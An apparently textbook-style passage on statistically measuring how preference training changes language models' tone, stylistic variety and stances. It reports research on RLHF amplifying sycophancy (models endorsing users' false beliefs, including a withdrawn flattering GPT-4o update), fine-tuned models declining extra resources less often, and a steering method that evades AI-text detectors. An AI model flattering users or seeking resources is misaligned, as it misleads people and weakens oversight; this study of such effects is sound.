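Researchers can get the same kind of interval by resampling. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two topics and used six paraphrases of each question. To estimate the uncertainty, he drew whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, and recalculated the result, repeating both steps 10,000 times. Resampling the paraphrases individually would have treated six versions of a question as six independent questions.

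More replies per prompt help less than more prompts do. The variance of an average share is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of replies per prompt, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between prompts and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between replies to the same prompt. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, going from one reply to four halves the variance. Even unlimited replies would remove only two thirds of it. Doubling the number of prompts always halves it. For an average share, 600 prompts with one reply each would therefore be better than 60 prompts with ten, but measures of variety need several replies to the same prompt.

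Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can distort the measured shift, and Miller advises against it. At temperature 0, the decoder always picks the most likely token. If a reply's tone depends on its first token, and training raises the probability of a warm opening from 49% to 51%, the measured share of warm replies jumps from 0% to 100%.

Sampling the same model twice and comparing the two samples is an easy way to check the whole procedure. Kaplan did this for 40 model versions. On the questions about resources, the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of them, as expected by chance. But the unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so he advises against treating differences of that size as meaningful.

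He also reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In our example, that is about 7 points if all the prompts behave alike and about 18 points if 24 prompts changed completely. A report of no change should therefore include how large a change the study could have missed. If the 90% interval runs from −3 to +5 points, a rise of up to 5 points is consistent with the data. For a tone that never appears in the sample, the $3/n$ rule gives the corresponding upper limit on its rate.

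Kaplan's experiments also show how an average can hide a shift. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, so these results come from supervised training, not preference training. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not move, although the share of replies that declined extra resources fell by about 18 points. The model's settings mattered just as much. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen3.5-9B declined extra resources 30 points less often than a version trained only on good advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, the two versions differed by about 1 point, which was within the noise.

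### Correcting the labeller's mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge's labels are right. Suppose that we check some of them by hand and find that the judge recognises 90% of warm replies (its **sensitivity**) and correctly rejects 80% of the others (its **specificity**). If the true warm share is $\theta$, the share that the judge reports is

$$p = \text{sens} \times \theta + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - \theta)$$

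Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

The corrected rate is $(0.3 + 0.8 - 1)/0.7$, or about 14%, before training and $(0.7 + 0.8 - 1)/0.7$, or about 71%, after training. The rise is therefore 57 points instead of 40, and the odds ratio is 15 instead of 5.4. The correction is large for the earlier model because most of its replies aren't warm, and the judge mislabels a fifth of those. Of the 180 replies from that model that the judge labeled warm, about 103 weren't.

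The correction adds uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Suppose people checked 100 warm replies and 100 others. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the first share becomes 14% with a margin of about 11 points, even if all the replies are independent. About three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so having the judge label thousands more replies would barely narrow the margin. People would need to check more replies that aren't warm.

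*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, combines both kinds of uncertainty in one procedure. Each round draws papers at random with all their reviews, draws a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that the hand-checked sample allows, and applies the correction. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds. To measure a shift from preference training, we would draw prompts instead of papers.

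The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0.7 here. It would be 0 for a judge that guessed at random, and the closer it is to 0, the more the correction magnifies errors. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this magnification is especially dangerous when researchers check the judge on one model and apply the same correction to another.

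For example, suppose that training doesn't change warmth, and 30% of replies are warm both before and after. But the trained model's formal replies contain more polite phrases, and the judge's specificity on them drops from 80% to 60%. The judge labels 41% of replies warm before training and 55% after. Correcting both figures with the old specificity gives 30% and 50%, so the correction increases the false rise from 14 points to 20.

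Fiedler found such differences when judges graded answers to biology questions. For one judge, the denominator was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one of his comparisons, using a shared correction gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. Lee and colleagues prove that a shared correction is safe when the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Preference training could well break that condition, since it changes how replies of every kind sound. People should therefore check a sample from each model.

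A separate sample also permits PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge's labels to make the estimate more precise. In Fiedler's simulations, it performed better than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge was poor. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI++ can be biased if the hand-checked replies differ systematically from the rest.

### Comparing several categories at once

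With more than two labels, researchers often want one number for the whole change. **Total variation** adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|$$

Suppose replies go from 30% warm, 20% blunt and 50% formal to 70% warm, 2% blunt and 28% formal. The differences are 40, 18 and 22 points, and the total variation is half their sum, or 0.40. At least 40% of replies would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other.

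The **Jensen-Shannon divergence**, which the previous section applied to next-token probabilities, also works for shares of replies. Another way to write it uses the entropy $H$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It measures how much, on average, knowing a reply's label helps identify which model wrote it. In this example it is 0.10, and it would be 0.69 if the label always identified the model.

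Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence treat rare tones differently. If blunt replies fall from 1% to 0% and formal replies rise from 49% to 50%, the total variation is 0.01. It is also 0.01 if one percentage point moves between warm and formal replies that each make up about half the total. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 70 times larger in the first case, because any blunt reply must then have come from the earlier model. Even so, it is only 0.0035, which is easy to miss.

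Neither measure can be negative, so random noise makes both too large on average. With ten equally common tones and 100 independent replies per sample, the total variation between two samples from the same model would average about 0.17. The baseline for a measured shift is therefore the average for two samples from the same model, rather than zero. Both measures also ignore direction, so a reader still needs the share of each tone in each model's replies to see which tones became more common.

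### Tests that need no labels

All of this depends on choosing the right categories. If training made the model ask more rhetorical questions and nobody labelled them, the shares would not show the change. Two kinds of test instead check for any difference between the two sets of text.

One method is to train a classifier to predict which model wrote a reply. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, mix the two samples, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the models write alike, the classifier should be right about half the time. In our example, we could train on the replies to 30 prompts and test on the 600 replies to the other 30. Accuracy above about 53.4% would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. A classifier that used only the judge's warm labels would reach 70%. Reading the replies on which the classifier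 is most confident can suggest what has changed.

The method is very sensitive. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that could tell the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B apart 96.8% of the time, though that difference reflects all of post-training, not only preference training. Their classifier also identified which of four post-trained models from different developers had written a reply 96.3% of the time, and 91.4% when the prompt asked for plain text without formatting. Shuffling the words of each reply made little difference to accuracy, so much of the signal lies in word choice. High accuracy doesn't prove a large change in tone, because a classifier could be right every time if one model opened every reply with "Certainly!" and the other never did.

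It can also miss a large change in variety. Sun and colleagues used a classifier to predict which of five temperatures, from 0 to 1, had produced a reply from one Llama model. It was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A single reply to a new prompt is weak evidence of whether the model would write the same thing again.

The other test, **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD), compares replies in pairs. It needs a function $k$, called a kernel, that says how similar two replies are. In the form that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use, it is

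$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are replies from one model and $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the other, all to the same prompt. If the models write alike, replies from different models are as similar as replies from the same model, and the result is zero. Let the kernel be 1 when two replies have the same label, warm or not, and 0 otherwise. If every prompt goes from 30% warm to 70%, two replies from the same model match 58% of the time and two from different models match 42% of the time. The MMD is then $0.58 + 0.58 - 0.84 = 0.32$.

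To find out whether a value is larger than chance would produce, a researcher shuffles the replies between the two models many times, recalculates the value each time, and compares the original with the results. The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. With the kernel above, the test would find no difference between two models that were equally warm but held opposite opinions. A kernel that is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise can in principle detect any difference, but long replies almost never match exactly, so the test would need an enormous sample.

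Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether companies that offer open models were really running the published version. Their most successful test was a simple one that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, it caught a typical alteration, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, 77% of the time. When a model had been briefly fine-tuned on computer code, the test also detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Such a test can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is in tone or, for example, spelling.

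### Measuring variety

Variety is a property of a set of replies, so researchers usually calculate it for each prompt and then average over prompts. Pooling the replies first would mix the variety of the questions with that of the answers. Four measures are common:

- **Distinct n-grams** divides the number of different word sequences of length $n$ by the total number. "I would support a ban" and "I would support a tax" contain eight two-word sequences, five of them different, so the score is 0.63. Longer texts repeat themselves more, and an adjusted version called EAD allows for this.
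- **Embedding distance** turns each reply into a vector with a separate network and averages the distance over all pairs.
- The **Vendi score** estimates how many completely different replies the set is worth. It starts with a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ replies. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it as $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Ten identical replies score 1, and ten that have nothing in common score 10.
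- **Contradiction between pairs** uses a network trained to decide whether one text contradicts another. A simple version is the share of pairs that do.

Each can give a different result. Suppose ten replies to the leaf blower question are split evenly for and against a ban, each with its own reason. After training, the model might give one stock answer on each side, repeated five times, or its reasons might stay as varied while nine of the ten replies favour the ban. For simplicity, the table treats replies with different reasons as having nothing in common.

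| | Before | Two stock answers | One side dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in favour of a ban | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Different replies | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Vendi score | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Contradicting pairs | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

In the middle column, most of the variety has gone but the stances are unchanged. In the last column, the variety remains but the stances are less balanced, which only the contradiction measure detects. That measure wouldn't detect a reversal of the model's opinion, however, because nine samples against and one in favour also give nine contradicting pairs.

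The Vendi score depends on what counts as similar. If the network that makes the vectors responded only to stance, the three scores would be 2, 2 and 1.4. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, therefore recommend first deciding whether to measure style or meaning, then choosing a network that captures it. They also distinguish how many groups a set of texts contains, how evenly the texts are spread over them, and how far apart the groups are. They tested 21 measures, and several tracked all three properties better than the most widely used one, the average distance between pairs.

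Average distance can rate a repetitive set of replies as more diverse than a varied one. Ten replies split evenly between two stock answers, with a distance of 1 between the two answers, have an average distance of 0.56. Ten different replies, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, have an average distance of only 0.5. The Vendi score ranks the varied set higher, at 5.3 compared with 2 for the repetitive set.

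A more basic weakness of counting word sequences is that it can't distinguish a new idea from a paraphrase. One test dataset contains groups of five story continuations by human writers, and each group has either five different ideas or five rewordings of one idea. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) report in *I've Seen How This Goes* that counting distinct n-grams separated the two kinds of group 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. A standard sentence embedding separated them 76% to 85% of the time.

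Their own measure feeds the replies to a base model in sequence and records how much the earlier ones help it predict the last. If the replies follow a pattern, the last one becomes easy to predict, even when nobody has named the pattern. The measure multiplies this score by how plausible each reply is on its own, because random characters are never predictable. It came close to the sentence embedding on some of the test data but did not beat it. The result also depends on which base model is used.

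Most measures of variety give random characters a high score. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore argue for counting only differences between replies of acceptable quality. Suppose an earlier model writes ten different replies, of which four make sense, while the trained model writes ten sensible replies that contain five different ideas. Raw variety has fallen from ten to five, but usable variety has risen from four to five. In their experiments with code and stories, preference-trained models often had less raw variety than models after SFT, but more usable variety.

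### Patterns that standard measures miss

Several measures together can still miss what a reader would notice. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used all four kinds of measure on the Olmo 3 models. Variety fell much more in the embeddings than in the word sequences. On creative writing prompts, the post-trained models' stories had converged in meaning, but the contradiction measure still classed them as logically distinct.

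In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues had four versions of OLMo 32B continue short stories from *The New Yorker* and measured how far the topic moved from each sentence to the next. Human writers tend to stay with a subject for a while and then jump. To capture this, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the steps by their average length. The result was 0.105 for the human writers, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO, and it stayed there after the final reinforcement learning stage. Preference training accounts for the drop from 0.089 to 0.081. The average step was slightly longer in the final model's stories than in the human ones, so the average distance between sentences would not have shown this loss of variation.

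Li and colleagues also used MMD to compare the models' style with that of the human authors. The base model was closest to the human style, at 0.25, but its style varied six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. After SFT, the distance was 0.41 and the variation was 0.84 times the human level. After DPO, the distance was 0.53 and the variation 0.49 times the human level. The distance has to be read together with the variation, because the base model's distance was low only because its styles were scattered so widely that they overlapped with human ones, not because it wrote much as people do.

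*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, tracks two other features of stories, the type of opening and the rise and fall of emotion over the plot. Both lost variety even in models trained with methods designed to preserve it. The evaluations of those methods had relied on word sequences and embeddings. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data implicitly favoured certain openings and emotional arcs, and that training amplified this bias.

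## Which tones and styles become more common, and which become rarer?

After post-training, language models' writing becomes more neutral, explicit and informational, and conflict, surprise and informality become rarer. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with a finished assistant, so it reflects SFT and reinforcement learning as well as preference training. One study of fiction separates the stages and finds changes at the preference stage too.

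### How recognisable is the style?

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version, continue the openings of 500 human texts. The texts were scientific abstracts, short fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, so length can't explain the differences they found.

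Their first measure is overlap with existing human writing. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of text, nearly all from before 2023. The overlap density is the average length of these runs:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

where $N$ is the number of words and $\ell_i$ is the length of the run that starts at word $i$. They also counted the share of words that fall in matching runs of ten words or more.

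| | Density: human | Base | Post-trained | Words in long runs: human | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 65% | 38% | 24% |
| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 68% | 26% | 12% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 52% | 13% | 8% |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 55% | 25% | 12% |

Post-trained models had the least overlap in every category. The human texts' scores are probably too high, because the collection draws on some of the same sources, so a text may match a copy of itself. Comparing base models with post-trained models is fairer, but even then low overlap isn't a fault, since a base model that recited its training data would have high overlap.

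The second measure is how often AI-text detectors flag a continuation. Pangram, the most accurate of the seven detectors Anand and colleagues tried, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts, which makes the odds of being flagged about 650 times higher after post-training. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The one exception was Fast-DetectGPT, which also flagged human writing too often to be reliable. They had filtered out garbled base-model texts beforehand, so gibberish doesn't explain the gap.

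The base model received the raw opening, while the assistant received an instruction to write such a piece and begin with the given words. When three assistants received the raw opening instead, they still showed Pangram-style gaps over their base models of 51 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 31 for Qwen2.5-7B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B. The prompt format therefore explains only part of the shift.

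The detector Pangram flagged fewer than one in ten texts from base models, though all of them were machine-written, so its score mostly reflects an assistant's manner and not machine authorship. The score doesn't show which features caused a text to be flagged, and, as with any classifier, it doesn't measure how far the text is from human writing. A low score doesn't mean the prose is good or natural either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anand and colleagues used as a judge, rated the base models' texts 1.7 points lower for fluency than the assistants' on a five-point scale.

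### Removing the style inside the network

Anand and colleagues then looked for the style in the networks' internal activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer as a model writes. Their method, PASTA, has four steps:

1. Have the base model and the assistant each continue 25 texts, and average each model's vectors at every layer.
2. Subtract the base model's average from the assistant's, which gives one direction per layer.
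3. Try removing each direction while the assistant writes, and keep the one that lowers Pangram's detection rate most.
4. Remove that direction while the assistant continues new texts.

For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the removal is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $\alpha = 1$ removes everything that lies along $v$ and smaller values remove part of it.

The share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 points in seven of eleven assistants, including from 100% to 2% for Gemma-2-9B. It fell by 36 points for Mistral-7B and by less than 10 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Removing random directions from four of the models lowered the share by at most 1.6 points, so the effect depends on which direction is removed.

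The texts usually became more direct, with less formatting and fewer polished phrases. But the judge rated them about three quarters of a point below the assistants' normal output for both fluency and relevance, although still above the base models' output. One essay on Chinese values lost its academic tone and used phrases like "that's change". Some of the fall in detection may therefore come from worse writing.

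The direction also depends on the detector used to choose it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a direction chosen using Pangram, Pangram still flagged 30% of texts and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 91%. With a direction chosen using Fast-DetectGPT, Pangram flagged 79% and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 22%. The two detectors evidently respond to different features of "AI-like style".

Anand and colleagues repeated the removal at different training stages. In Tülu 3, removal after SFT lowered the share of texts that Pangram flagged by 12 to 59 points, depending on the type of text. After DPO, it had no effect on three of the five types and lowered the share by 4 and 12 points on the other two. The style was still present, since Pangram flagged 99% of the finished model's texts, but removing a single direction no longer worked, perhaps because later training had spread the style over several directions. In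 OLMo 3, removal already had little effect after SFT.

For the models where removal worked, post-training had not destroyed the ability to write more plainly. But the experiment alters the running network, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary user could get the same plainness with a prompt.

### Register and genre

Linguists have a more descriptive way to compare styles, Douglas Biber's 1988 multidimensional analysis. It counts 67 grammatical and lexical features and groups those that tend to occur together into six dimensions. One dimension runs from "involved" writing, with many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and words like "believe", to informational writing. Another measures how much a text relies on the reader knowing the situation rather than spelling out what it refers to.

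In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) applied this method to continuations by 16 models. Each model received the first 500 words of 500 British texts from many genres, and the rest of each text served as the human comparison (described in their companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, 2025). Because human authors also change style partway through a text, they divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts.

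Most models wrote texts that were more informational, less involved, less abstract and more explicit in their references than the human texts. The shift towards explicit reference was often very large, while most models stayed fairly close to the human texts in how narrative they were.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two halves of a human text. The older base model davinci-002 also came close, especially on explicit reference. In one example from Milička and colleagues, a memoir's author reflects on saying "Hope so!" all the time. The base Llama continued in the same plain, uncertain voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote that hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving" and used many adjectives.

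The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B failed completely on some texts, whose scores clustered near the same extreme values on the informational and persuasive dimensions regardless of the original. This is the cleanest base-to-assistant comparison in the benchmark, but it covers all of post-training rather than preference training alone.

The genre effects come from another pair of models, the completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Style shifted between them mainly in humour, general fiction, mysteries and romance, while journalism and academic prose stayed much the same. The completion version had also been through RLHF, so this comparison is between two post-trained models and doesn't show that post-training affects fiction most. The style of davinci-002, which had no such training, differed from human text with no strong pattern by genre.

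Prompts can cause shifts of this kind without any training. With the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with a short prompt. The benchmark also gave the chat models, but not the base models, an instruction to continue "in the same manner and style". The results therefore measure how well the chat models imitate a style on request, and their default style could be further from the human texts.

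The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored about as badly as the worst models did in English. Milička and colleagues found no base model that wrote usable Czech, so they could not tell how much of the shift came from post-training.

### Emotion in stories, stage by stage

The OLMo 32B experiment by Li and colleagues measured emotion as well as topic and style. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each emotion category when the models continued stories from *The New Yorker*. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust.

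| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Fear or nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness or loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

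Nearly half of the base model's sentences expressed conflict, far more than in human writing. SFT caused most of the drop in conflict and took it below the human level. DPO, the preference stage, halved surprise and curiosity and raised the share of neutral sentences from 35% to 43%. The final stage changed little.

DPO may have increased the share of neutral sentences by suppressing some other tones rather than by promoting neutrality. From SFT to DPO, surprise and curiosity fell to about half their earlier share, and conflict to about four fifths. The shares of neutral, fearful, sad, warm and other sentences all grew by similar factors, between 1.19 and 1.27, and there were 3.9 neutral sentences for every sad one both before and after. We would expect this pattern if training made surprise and conflict less likely and the rest filled the gap in proportion. The evidence is only suggestive,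 because these are shares of sentences pooled across thousands of stories.

None of these tones disappeared. Even in the finished model, about one sentence in 13 expresses conflict.

The preference stage had a similar effect on the two other sources that Li and colleagues used. The combined share of surprise, curiosity and conflict fell from 23% to 20% in continuations of stories from a writing workshop, and from 31% to 18% in continuations of stories from a public website. The finished model also responded less to the kind of story it was continuing. Its combined share differed by only 3.3 percentage points between the three sources, compared with up to 17.8 points among human authors.

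As in the other studies, the base model received only the story, while the later versions received an instruction. Li and colleagues therefore gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. On the *New Yorker* stories, this lowered its combined share of surprise, curiosity and conflict from 79% to 69%, still far above the 37% after SFT. The instruction had a much larger effect on stylistic variation between stories, which fell from 3.0 to 0.7 times the human level, compared with 0.5 after SFT and 0.3 after DPO. Much of the apparent loss of stylistic variation between the base model and SFT therefore came from the prompt. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between SFT and DPO, because both versions received the same prompt.

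Li and colleagues calculate that the emotion classifier's measured error rate would shrink a true gap of 20 points to about 10, and they conclude that the real differences are probably larger than the measured ones. That follows only if the classifier makes the same kinds of error on human and model text, and Fiedler's results on judge models give reason to doubt this assumption.

In three other model families, the combined share on the *New Yorker* stories also fell from the base model to the assistant: 68% to 39% for Qwen2.5-32B, 68% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% to 33% for Gemma-3-12B. These comparisons don't separate the effects of the training stages. The OLMo experiment also doesn't show what in the preference data caused the change. Li and colleagues list several possibilities, including raters' preference for conventional stories, but did not vary the data to test them.

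### Do base models already write like this?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training isn't the cause of the "AI voice". He counted 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models. He then divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a sample of training documents:

$$\text{amplification ratio} = \frac{\text{frequency in the model's output}}{\text{frequency in the corpus}}$$

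On average, 20 of the 24 features appeared at rates more than 10% above or below their corpus rates. "In conclusion" appeared about 50 times as often as in the corpus and bullet points about 31 times as often, while semicolons appeared at 3% of their corpus rate. Base models also diverged from the corpus, and the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models was not statistically significant in any of the four pairs.

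| Pair | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

His explanation has two parts. First, the prompts all asked for essays on topics such as remote work and climate change, and such essays contain more headings and lists than the average document. Second, once a text has some structure, more tends to follow, since a numbered "1." makes a "2." very likely.

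The first part also explains most of the apparent conflict with Anand and colleagues. Suppose that 1% of all documents in a corpus contain bullet points, but 40% of human-written explainers do. A base model uses them in 50% of its explainers and an assistant in 90%. Compared with the whole corpus, the base model uses bullet points 50 times as often and the assistant 90 times as often, so both look extreme. Compared with human explainers, the ratios are 1.25 and 2.25, and most of the excess appears only after post-training. Mahapatra used a whole-corpus baseline, while Anand and colleagues compared models with human continuations of the same openings.

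The ratios also depend heavily on the choice of corpus. The largest ratio in the study is for headings in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, at about 2,100 times the corpus rate. Mahapatra compared OLMo with a sample of Dolma, its training corpus, in which headings were extremely rare. Headings were about 800 times as common in his sample of the Pile, the corpus he used for most other models. Measured against that sample, the same OLMo texts would have a ratio of about 2.6. The apparent rarity of semicolons in model output also depends on the corpus, because the Pile sample contains six times as many semicolons as the Dolma sample. The Pile includes a lot of computer code, where semicolons are common.

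The p-values don't rule out an effect of post-training. The mean ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test can easily miss a real difference when the ratios are this uneven. Headings alone account for 87 of the 104.6 points in the OLMo average. The Mistral pair also combines a base model from version 0.3 with an assistant from version 0.2.

Mahapatra's results show that a base model isn't a neutral starting point. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the corpus rate, the highest ratio of any model tested. That figure is uncertain, since at the reported rate the phrase would occur only about 18 times in the Pile sample. Milička and colleagues note that recent base models such as Llama may have trained on text written by other language models. Such a base model could pick up an assistant's habits before any post-training, and comparing it with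 its own assistant would then understate the effect of post-training.

### From preferences to habits

If preference training makes a style more common, judges should prefer responses with that style, the reward model should give them higher scores, and the trained model should produce more of them. A change in the output alone could also come from the examples used in SFT.

Even a slight preference for **longer replies** can become a strong habit at the usual small values of $\beta$. Li and colleagues' stories averaged 31 sentences after SFT and 42 after DPO. These figures describe only the final output, and the model may have become better at following instructions, since the prompt specified a length and the human originals averaged 55 sentences. For the earlier steps, Anand and colleagues cite *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) on the judgements and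 *A Long Way to Go* (2024) on the link between length and reward in RLHF.

**Agreement with the user** has the most developed theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that endorse it and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share of endorsing replies before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those replies and $m_0$ the average over the others. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the share of endorsing replies changes by

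$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Agreement therefore rises whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If $p$ is 30% and every endorsing reply scores half a point higher than every correction, the share of endorsing replies rises to 41% at $\beta = 1$ and to 98.5% at $\beta = 0.1$.

Only the average rewards matter when $\beta$ is large, but a few replies with very high rewards can decide the outcome when it is small. Suppose that every correction gets a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten endorsing replies get 0 and one in ten gets 2, perhaps because it is especially charming. Corrections then have the higher average reward, at 0.5 compared with 0.2. Starting from 30%, agreement falls to 28% at $\beta = 2$, but it rises to 50% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to over 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who checked only the average rewards would therefore predict the wrong direction at the two smaller values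 of $\beta$.

Shapira and colleagues add that the effect nearly vanishes if the model is confident of the truth, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This is true only when reward pressure is weak. If 1% of replies endorse the false belief but earn half a point more reward than the others, their share rises to 60% at $\beta = 0.1$.

They trace the reward gap to the raters and prove conditions under which a bias towards agreement in the raters' comparisons produces the same bias in the reward model. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every setup they tried. The experiments therefore support the claims about the reward model and the output, while the link to the raters rests mainly on the theory. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. They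 prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest to the ordinary RLHF model in KL divergence.

The best-known real case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. This fits their theory, but it is the developer's diagnosis, not a controlled test of the preference data or the reward model, and the training had changed in several ways.

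**Overused words** are harder to trace. Juzek and Ward (2025) study the influence of human feedback on overuse in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. Mahapatra's counts of "delve into" and "robust" cover only the final output, but a base model also uses "delve into" at a high rate, so preference training can't be the only source. Stories also repeat the same names, settings and professions. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hamilton and Mimno that traces this repetition to preference data rather than the text used for base training.

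A direct test would use pairs of sentences that differ only in the suspect word or phrase, such as "delve into" and "look at". Raters would choose between the two sentences, and the reward model would score them. The change in each sentence's log-probability after preference training would then show whether the model had moved towards the wording that the raters and reward model favoured.

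## Do opinions and stances shift in the same way?

Opinions and stances shift only partly in the same way as style. After post-training, both a model's style and its answers to contested questions vary less from one sample to the next. But some of the lost variety of opinion reappears within single answers, because assistants often present two sides where a base model picks one. The few studies that separate the training stages suggest that SFT does more than preference training to set a model's stances.

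Three different changes can reduce the variety of stances. Suppose we ask the leaf blower question 100 times and sort the replies into four groups:

| | Before | One side takes over | Both sides in one reply | Model declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a ban | 50 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| Against a ban | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Presents both sides | 5 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| Takes no position, gives no arguments | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 |

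The entropy of the stances is 1.01 before training and 0.59 in each of the other columns, so you can't tell from entropy alone which change happened. The changes differ greatly for users, who hear one opinion nearly every time in the second column, the arguments for both in the third, and neither in the last.

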